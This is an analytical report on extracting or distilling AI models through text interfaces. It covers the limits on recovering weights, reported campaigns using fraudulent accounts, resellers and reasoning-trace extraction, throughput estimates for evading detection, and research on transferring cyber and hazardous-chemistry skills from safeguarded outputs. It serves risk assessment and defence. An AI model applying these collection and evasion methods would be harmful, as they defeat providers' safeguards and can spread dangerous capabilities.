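A million tokens therefore carry at most about 2 megabytes. According to Carlini and colleagues, developers typically store each weight of a large production model in 4 or 8 bits. A trillion 8-bit weights take up a terabyte, nearly 500,000 times as much data as the million tokens carry.

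Better methods and more computing power cannot close this gap. Any procedure for turning transcripts into weights gives at most one answer per transcript, and there are far fewer possible transcripts than possible sets of weights. If all sets of weights are equally plausible beforehand, the chance of finding the right one is at most 2^(16.6*n* − 8,000,000,000,000). For a million tokens, this is effectively zero.

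A larger collection doesn't help much. At Mythos Preview's prices, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $13,000 and carry at most 208 megabytes, or 0.02% of the size of the weights. Matching the size of the weights would take around 480 billion tokens, which would cost $60 million. Collecting them in two weeks would require about 400,000 tokens per second.

The true requirement would be higher still, because text is predictable. A token that the outsider could have guessed with 50% confidence carries one bit, not 16.6. And when a model picks its words partly at random, some of the information in the answer comes from the random draw rather than the weights.

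The bound assumes that the outsider starts with no knowledge of the weights. If a company had made its restricted model by lightly adjusting a public one, an outsider who knew which public model it had used would need only the differences, which could be small enough to be sent through a text interface.

This limit also loosens when the interface returns scores. If it returned 20 tokens with a 32-bit score for each, it would supply up to 970 bits per step. The break-even point would then fall to about 8 billion steps, which would cost around $1 million in output tokens at the same prices. The model's main protection would be that nobody knows how to work back from the scores to the inner layers.

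Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, give some reason to take scores seriously. They proved that an efficient algorithm can reproduce a model's behaviour from its full lists of scores, without recovering its weights, if a large table of those scores is close enough to a much simpler one. Real models have this property to some degree, but the proof needs a much closer fit than the researchers measured. The error they measured fell so slowly that halving it would take a table about 1,000 times as complex. Their demonstration used a tiny model that writes children's stories, and the copy's output included a sentence about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

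### Why imitation needs far less

The bound applies to copying a particular set of weights. Many different sets of weights can do the same job, and someone who wants a useful model needs only one of them. They can also start from a public model already trained on the language and on broad general knowledge. They then need the restricted model's answers only for what the public model lacks.

In the BERT experiment, each answer was a stretch of text from a passage. If a passage has 256 words, identifying the first and last word of the answer takes at most 16 bits, so all 87,599 answers would fit into only about 175 kilobytes. That was enough to bring a public BERT within 4.5 points of the original. Krishna and colleagues also tried a model without BERT's general training in language. It scored 79.5 after learning from the original's answers to sensible questions, but only 58.9 after learning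 from its answers to nonsense ones. Most of the copy's ability had come from the public model that the attackers started with.

Research on text-only extraction now largely involves training a student model on the teacher's answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks and tests budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. All six do this, and none attempts to recover the teacher's weights. In the main comparison, the teacher had 70 billion parameters and the student 8 billion, so the student could not have held a copy of the teacher's weights at the same precision.

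## How much output have outsiders collected, and how fast?

A student model learns from a teacher model's answers, and several developers have published counts of how many answers outsiders took from their models. They usually count exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and the model's reply. All the large counts come from Anthropic and concern models that were on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The known campaigns therefore show how fast a determined company can collect answers from a model it can buy access to. A few people with brief access to a restricted model would usually collect far less.

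### The February accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large pools of fake accounts. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

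MiniMax mainly wanted agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work through a programming job in many steps. Moonshot wanted that too, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek ran a much smaller but more varied campaign. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, producing grades that can guide another model's training. It also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

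Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax also fitted that company's public product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

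OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

### The volumes grew over the summer

By the summer, the reported figures were much larger than in February. In June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a campaign by operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report gave a far higher figure for Alibaba and new figures for several other companies. The last row below covers a separate campaign against OpenAI.

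| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
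| Moonshot, in part | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 attempts | 8,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its whole February total in about four hours.

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods but differ widely. If both are right, Alibaba's operators made at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed when it wrote to the senators.

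The OpenAI campaign is much smaller, partly because OpenAI's count was narrower. In late September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to obtain hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI found activity going back to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw about 16,000 requests of one suspicious type from over 4,000 users, or about four each. It later found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) calls the 16,000 "attempted requests", so outsiders may have obtained far fewer reasoning traces.

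OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of this activity on people associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It gave no technical evidence. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, when asked, said it was withholding further information for security reasons.

### An exchange is not always a training example

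Anthropic's totals cover several kinds of use. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. During ten days in June, most of Zhipu's traffic was for cleaning data it had already collected. Alibaba's operators also used Claude to help build training systems and research model designs, though it isn't clear how much of that work Anthropic included in the 151 million.

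Agentic work inflates the counts too. A program that uses Claude to fix a bug may send dozens of requests, each adding a little to the same conversation. If a typical coding job took 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would amount to 260,000 jobs. That is still a large collection, but much less varied than 13 million separate questions.

Some exchanges produce nothing useful. Anthropic describes one unnamed lab that spent more than 12,000 requests testing ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and most of those requests failed. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the ones that worked. This kind of trial and error could use up most of an outsider's access if their query budget is small.

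On the other hand, the counts leave out anything the developers failed to detect and any transcripts the companies bought. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, so a lab can acquire the model's answers without sending it any prompts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts from such vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

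### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic had a stake in how people read these numbers. In February it argued that, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, the campaigns strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic's letter about Alibaba reached the senators before a hearing on AI. In it, Anthropic warned that such campaigns turn hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for rivals of the United States.

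In April, a White House memo also accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through proxy accounts (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cited Anthropic's allegation against MiniMax while arguing that distillation lets Chinese developers secure gains from each generation of American models. Readers often can't tell whether a government document that repeats a company's accusation relies on separate intelligence or on the company's own data.

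These interests don't make the figures false, and the volumes are probably the most reliable part because Anthropic can count the traffic in its own logs. Identifying the company behind an account takes more inference, although metadata that matches named employees is good evidence. The least certain part is how much the answers contributed to a finished model, because Anthropic couldn't inspect the machines used for training. Outside researchers have seen possible signs of copying in some open-weight models, but in The Stack's *Stolen valor* they stress that they have no proof.

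### The agencies' list has a problem with dates

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

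The agencies also list the American models that each company used, but their account of DeepSeek contains an error. They say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its own V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (end of September 2025). These models came out too late to have supplied data for the original V3 or R1.

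DeepSeek did release updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist by the middle of 2025, when the stated period ends. Perhaps someone merged evidence from several periods into one list. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which is odd because OpenAI offers that model as a free download, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without fraudulent accounts.

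The errors make the lists a poor guide to which American model supplied data for which Chinese one, or when. They don't refute the general charge, which several companies support with their own observations. The same document contains the most striking claim about speed, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

### How quickly can outsiders harvest a new model?

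The best evidence on speed concerns MiniMax. Anthropic was already watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. Anthropic doesn't name the model or give the date. The speed is plausible because MiniMax already had accounts and prompts, and may have needed to change little more than the model name in each request. In the (*Q*, *D*, *P*) framework, MiniMax had built up its data budget *D* in advance.

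Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign lasted either, so the amount that MiniMax took from the new model is unknown. Half of the daily traffic would have been 65,000 exchanges if the 13 million were spread evenly over 100 days, or more than 200,000 if they were spread over 30. At either rate, a company with this kind of operation in place could collect a large data set from a new model within a week.

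The claim about Kimi K3 would be a more impressive case because it involves a finished model. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the first to make it, on 22 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable while developing K3. He also said that Moonshot had built a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale.

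If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, it had at most 38 days to collect them, filter them and train on them before unveiling the model. Fable 5 was released on 9 June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 early on 17 July Beijing time (16 July in the United States). The public could use Fable 5 for about 19 of those days, because Anthropic took it offline on the evening of 12 June and restored it on 1 July. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) says that K3 was due to go public by 27 July, so Moonshot had about ten more days if it kept training the model until then.

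Moonshot could have collected enough answers in 19 days without difficulty. At the average rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot between May and July, it would have collected about 4.75 million exchanges, and even a tenth of that would be a substantial data set. It is more doubtful that Moonshot had time to train K3 on them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), and Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model that size before Fable 5 came out. If Moonshot did use data from Fable 5, it was probably in the last stage of training, when developers refine a model that can already do most of what they want.

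Anthropic's own report gives little support to the agencies' claim about Moonshot and Fable. It describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and says that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed in that ten-day period went to Opus. It also says that only one distillation case involved Fable, and it mentions Fable only in Zhipu's case. Zhipu wanted Fable's cybersecurity skills, but the safeguards spoiled its results, so it switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic had the logs and good reason to publicise a theft from its best public model, so its silence about Moonshot and Fable counts somewhat against the claim. The agencies may have had another source, or Moonshot may have got Fable transcripts from a reseller.

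*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said on 21 July that K3 was not a distilled replica of existing models and that its gains came mainly from original work on its architecture. His statement doesn't rule out some use of Claude's answers. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was criticising K3 at the time, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers said there was no evidence for the accusation of copying. Moonshot could have collected plenty of Fable 5's answers in the time available, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did, or that they contributed much to K3.

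Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. The busiest days of the campaign against OpenAI came a week later, so the requests made on those days can't have helped produce the model it unveiled.

### From days of access to numbers of answers

Investigators often know roughly how long outsiders had access to a model but not how much they collected. Investigators can make a first estimate by multiplying the number of accounts by the number of answers each account receives per day and by the number of days.

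The February campaigns collected 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. Five people who each send 100 prompts a day for two weeks would collect 7,000 answers, as many as ten or eleven of those accounts did on average. This assumes that they work all 14 days, that every prompt gets a usable answer, and that they type every prompt themselves, at about one every five minutes over an eight-hour day. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April was in roughly this situation, although nobody has published how many prompts it sent.

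Using a simple program changes the amount of output collected more than adding days does. The table compares the five people with three automated cases. The first is a single account at the average rate of Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day, when more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges. The other two assume that each answer takes 30 seconds, the programs run day and night, and the provider doesn't limit them to a slower rate.

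| Who is collecting | One hour | One day | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people typing | 60 | 500 | 7,000 |
| One account at Alibaba's peak rate | 36 | 860 | 12,000 |
| One program, one request at a time | 120 | 2,880 | 40,000 |
| Fifty such programs at once | 6,000 | 144,000 | 2 million |

Two million answers would be more than half the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. They would cost about $260,000 at the prices Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, assuming 200-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The 7,000 answers would cost about $900, though an intruder using someone else's account might not pay for either set.

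Outsiders can reach the higher figures only if nobody notices their traffic. The copying companies kept their traffic per account low, probably to avoid detection. Moonshot's relay sent fewer than six requests a day through each of its 5,380 accounts, and the users in OpenAI's busiest two days averaged two a day. Outsiders with a single stolen login to a restricted model can't spread their traffic like this, so the more requests they send, the more they risk losing the account. A login at a large partner company might be an exception, because a company scanning millions of lines of code may already send enough requests to hide a few thousand more.

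Outsiders who lose access to a restricted model may also struggle to regain it. Alibaba's operators had two main pools of accounts and quickly moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first. That works when anybody can open an account with a credit card and a false name. A restricted model has far fewer accounts, and the developer knows which organisation holds each one, so cutting off one login is much more likely to end the collection.

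If each request set off an hour of agentic work, the fifty programs would complete only 16,800 tasks in two weeks, instead of collecting 2 million answers. Unlike MiniMax, people who stumble on a restricted model probably wouldn't have a stock of good prompts ready, which would reduce the number further.

Stored transcripts are the main exception to these estimates. An organisation with legitimate access to a restricted model may keep months of its own prompts and the model's answers. Someone who copied that archive in an hour would have far more output than they could get by querying the model for an hour, and the developer's logs would record only the organisation's ordinary use.

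## How much ability can a small set of outputs transfer?

Five people typing prompts by hand could collect about 7,000 answers from a restricted model in two weeks. Researchers have nearly doubled a student model's score on a hard mathematics test by training it on only 1,000 answers from a teacher model, but others have seen little improvement from far larger collections. Much of the difference comes from what the student could already do and whether the answers include the teacher's reasoning.

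### How distillation works

Distillation through a text interface begins with a list of prompts. The outsider sends each prompt *x* to the teacher, stores the reply *y*, and trains the student to write *y* when it receives *x*. Hasan expresses this as choosing the student's weights, θ, to minimise a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

The sum runs over every stored pair, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student writes exactly the teacher's reply. The loss is small when the student gives the teacher's replies a high probability.

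A language model writes one token at a time, so the loss for a single reply is itself a sum over tokens:

−Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the teacher's token at position *t*, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the teacher replies with the tokens "It", "is" and "102". If the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 3.10, most of it from "102". Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the teacher's tokens more likely. Raising the probability of "102" to 0.4 would cut the loss to about 1.7. The student could reach this same loss by learning to multiply or by memorising this one product.

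If the interface also returns the teacher's reasoning, the outsider can train the student on that too. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, split the loss into two parts, one for the reasoning *r* and one for the final answer *a*:

L = −log p_θ(r | x) − λ log p_θ(a | x, r)

A larger λ gives more weight to the answer. The student learns to write out the working and then reach an answer from it.

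In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible token. Commercial interfaces don't expose enough information for that, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 model, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what outsiders do with a model's text.

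### Style without ability

The Stanford model Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made cheap imitation look very powerful. The researchers started with 175 human-written tasks and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write many more and answer them, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on these examples for less than $100. When five of the researchers compared the two models' answers blind, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

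Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such copies more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on more of this data brought little or no improvement on tests of factual knowledge and programming. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the raters often missed the errors in their answers.

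The way the loss works probably explains part of this. Every answer in the collection has the teacher's tone and layout, so the student trains on them thousands of times, whereas a particular fact may appear only once.

Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. On Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 20 before any imitation. Training it on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations lowered this to 15, while training it on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test raised it to 27. ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow training therefore closed most of the gap with ChatGPT on this kind of question, using fewer answers than five people could collect by hand in two weeks.

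### What 1,000 reasoning examples did

Two years later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller collection in *s1*. They gathered 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking produced a full reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on these examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

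The main test was a 30-question American mathematics competition from 2024. The table shows the student's scores before training and after training on different collections.

| Training examples | Competition score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| 1,000 at random from the 59,000 | 36.7% |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% |

Making the student keep working when it would have stopped early raised the score to 56.7%. The test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so using all 59,000 examples added just one correct answer.

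Much larger collections can still help. DeepSeek trained a related 32-billion-parameter student on about 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model, and the student scored 72.6% on the same competition. DeepSeek used a different teacher and different training methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 1,000 examples produced about half the improvement that a very large collection could.

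Users could see Gemini's full reasoning when Muennighoff and colleagues did this work. Google later hid it, and Interconnects suggests that fear of distillation was the likely reason.

### Why the two results don't conflict

The student models in the two studies started with very different abilities. LLaMA 13B had weak general knowledge, and ChatGPT's answers to miscellaneous questions couldn't supply the missing facts. Qwen2.5-32B had already learned a great deal of mathematics. It mostly needed to learn to work at length, check its steps and try again, and 1,000 examples were enough to teach it that. In the BERT extraction experiments, too, most of the copy's ability came from the public model that the attackers started with.

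A few examples can therefore help a strong student model use what it nearly knows, but they teach it little else. This explanation fits most of the evidence, though it is a little too simple. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful approaches more likely. The paper uses pass@*k*, the chance that a model gets at least one correct answer in *k* attempts. When *k* is large, pass@*k* gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

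In almost every case, reinforcement learning improved the students' single-attempt accuracy more than distillation did. Distillation improved pass@*k* more at high *k*. After distillation, the students could produce some correct solutions that they had almost never produced before, though not reliably. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy. So the teacher's answers can extend what a student can do, and an outsider who can afford further training can then turn occasional successes into regular ones.

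This further training is expensive for someone who has only transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs collected and the computing power available for training. Javaheri and colleagues couldn't afford reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters.

An outsider in late 2026 probably couldn't repeat the gain in *s1* by collecting another 1,000 mathematics solutions, because the developers of many open models have already made that easy improvement through extensive training in long reasoning. Outputs collected during brief access would probably be most useful for a specialised skill, such as developing exploits, where the open model has much of the background knowledge but little training in applying it.

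### From 100 answers to 10,000

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues is the most direct test of whether collecting more answers helps. They used a teacher and a student that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They built a pool of 100,000 prompts, of which 80% were ordinary chat requests and the rest came from public question sets in mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. They then measured the students' average scores on six public tests for four methods at three query budgets.

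| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher's full answers | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Copy them, then learn to prefer them to the student's own | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| Copy only the bare answers | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| Invent new questions and follow-ups | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |

Only one method improved steadily, and it gained just over half a point from a hundredfold increase in queries. The method that used bare answers lost more than five points. Differences of a point or less may well be noise, but there is no sign that the students became more capable as the collection grew.

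This result is similar to the earlier finding about broad imitation. Most of the prompts were everyday chat, while the tests covered subjects such as science and arithmetic. The student model had also already been through Meta's instruction training. Because the results start at 100 queries, they measure only what answers after the first hundred added.

Part of the decline may also come from the training itself. The student that copied full answers became more repetitive, with repeats making up about 46% of the four-token sequences in its replies at 10,000 queries, compared with 12% at 100. Its replies also became much less like the teacher's. Good examples shouldn't have this effect, so someone who adjusted the training settings for the larger collection might have done better, though an outsider would have to find those settings too.

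Resembling the teacher turned out to be different from matching its ability. At 1,000 queries, the student trained on bare answers had almost the best test score, but it resembled the teacher by far the least because it had never seen the teacher's full replies. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained strongly resembled their teacher but gained little ability.

Hasan also measured resemblance by asking a separate model to pick out which of two replies came from the teacher. Guessing would be right half the time. The judge was right about 66% of the time with an untrained Qwen student and about 58% after distillation. The replies still differed in formatting and in style, which is the easiest thing to copy. They also differed on technical questions and on prompts that Hasan had deliberately altered.

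### Choosing what to ask

CNAS notes that developers can target specific skills through what they ask and how often. *s1* shows that the choice of questions can matter. Its student model got four more answers right out of 30 when trained on the 1,000 selected problems than when trained on a random 1,000.

Le and colleagues studied how to choose prompts when each query to the teacher is costly. They wanted to train students with at most a billion parameters from teachers such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5. Their method, BRIDGE, puts an open model, the assistant, between teacher and student. The assistant usually has around 7 billion parameters and runs on the outsider's own machines.

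The assistant first attempts a large set of questions with known answers. Each question gets a difficulty score based on −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the assistant gave to the correct answer. BRIDGE also groups the questions by meaning and gives each group a share of the queries, because choosing only the hardest questions would concentrate the queries on a few awkward topics. With 500 queries and ten groups, a group containing 30% of the questions would get about 150 queries. A group containing 0.2% would get only one, but BRIDGE sets a minimum of five per group.

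Within each group, BRIDGE ranks questions by

s = αD + (1 − α)N

where *D* is the difficulty, *N* is the distance from a few well-spread example questions, and α sets the balance between them. The teacher then answers each selected question once, with its reasoning. The assistant trains on these answers, writes its own reasoning for the whole question set, and passes that on to the tiny student.

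Le and colleagues tested this on medical concepts, law and Federal Reserve statements. They report that students trained with BRIDGE, which used 3–5% of the full query budget, beat students trained directly on the teacher's answers to every question. The paper gives the BRIDGE students' improvement as 28–41% in the abstract and 23–41% in the introduction.

These results don't show that a well-chosen 5% of the answers can transfer as much ability as the full set, because the assistant also contributed a lot of its own knowledge and unlimited extra examples. The assistant was an open model, which an outsider could use without access to the restricted one. The method also needs a set of questions with known answers, which may not exist for the skills that make a restricted model worth accessing. The student models were so small that their gains are weak evidence of how much a large open model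 would improve.

Hasan found less benefit from clever prompt selection. Choosing prompts on which teacher and student disagreed didn't consistently beat a random sample spread evenly across categories. BRIDGE also spreads its queries across topics, so both studies support broad coverage within the subject being copied. An outsider can do all this selection before the access window opens.

### Full reasoning or a summary?

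Leading companies usually hide the full reasoning trace and show a summary. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that extracted reasoning can help others reproduce a model's abilities, and two months later it published an experiment on this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The detailed scores are in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

The teacher was a model from OpenAI's leading Astra class, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries users can see and the other on the full reasoning, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs inside browsers, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro.

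OpenAI also varied how much reasoning the students could do during the tests. The largest budget was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count, and another was about 16,000.

| Test and reasoning budget | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, largest | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, largest | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
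| SEC-bench Pro, largest | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, about 16,000 tokens | After | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student that had seen full reasoning did clearly better than the other student on both tests when given a large token budget, but worse on ExploitBench when the budget was small. It had probably learned to work through problems at length and ran out of tokens before finishing, while the other student had learned to work more compactly. If so, full reasoning is most useful to someone who can also run the student for a long time on each task.

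Reinforcement learning raised scores more than full reasoning traces did. The student trained on summaries scored 26.2% and 30.6% after reinforcement learning, while training on full traces alone gave 20.3% and 13.3%. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries had scored almost zero on SEC-bench Pro. The reported scores don't include a student trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher, so we can't tell from them how much of the final ability came from OpenAI's model.

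The Japanese report and the shorter English account, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), also omit the amount of training data. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI is concerned that large quantities of full reasoning would give a student model skills it could apply beyond the original tasks. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning traces carry useful cyber skill. But without the number of transcripts, it is unclear whether a few people with two weeks of access could collect enough to get a similar result.

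OpenAI had a reason to want this answer, because it was defending its decision to hide its models' reasoning from customers. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

Academic researchers have found that summaries reveal more than OpenAI's scores suggest. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained models to produce detailed synthetic reasoning from a teacher model's answers, with or without its summaries. The synthetic reasoning overlapped heavily with the real traces where those were available, and training on it substantially improved student models.

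Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether rebuilt reasoning is as useful as the original. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on each kind and measured its performance on mathematics. The student trained only on rebuilt reasoning was behind straight after distillation, but reinforcement learning essentially closed the gap, and both students did better than one that had reinforcement learning alone. The pattern was the same with two commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Rebuilt reasoning doesn't have to match what the teacher wrote, as long as it prepares the student well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

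Several differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to contradict OpenAI's. According to the published accounts, OpenAI trained its weaker student on the summaries themselves, whereas Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries first. OpenAI also tested long cybersecurity tasks, while Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics problems, which are shorter and have solutions that are easier to reconstruct from a few key steps. A summary of several hours of security work may well leave out details that no other model could fill in. Even in the Javaheri experiments, students sometimes forgot more on an easier arithmetic test after training on rebuilt reasoning than after training on the original.

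It is therefore only partly reassuring if an outsider with brief access received summaries instead of full traces. Summaries are probably less useful than the same number of full traces for difficult cyber work, and perhaps about as useful for mathematics. The outsider can also reconstruct the traces after access ends.

### When harmless answers teach harmful skills

A student model can also gain dangerous abilities from harmless answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on harmless answers that a leading model's safeguards had let through, then tested the open models on hazardous chemistry. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading model. The effect grew with more data and with a more capable teacher model.

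This finding fits the account of what student models already know. An open model has been trained on a great deal of chemistry, and better examples of how to approach technical problems could help it apply that knowledge to harmful tasks as well as legitimate ones. The finding also means that investigators can't dismiss an incident just because every recorded answer was harmless. But it concerns one field and deliberate training, and gives no reason to think that a few thousand answers about building websites would have the same effect.

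### How much do rivals gain?

Companies whose models others have copied say rivals benefit greatly. In its February accusations, Anthropic said competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently.

Lambert disagreed in Interconnects soon afterwards. He accepted that Anthropic had reason for concern, and that copying could give a "massive" boost in a particular skill, especially to a laboratory with no training programme for that skill. But he didn't think copying was crucial to the overall quality of Chinese models, or that it would measurably change how far they trail American ones.

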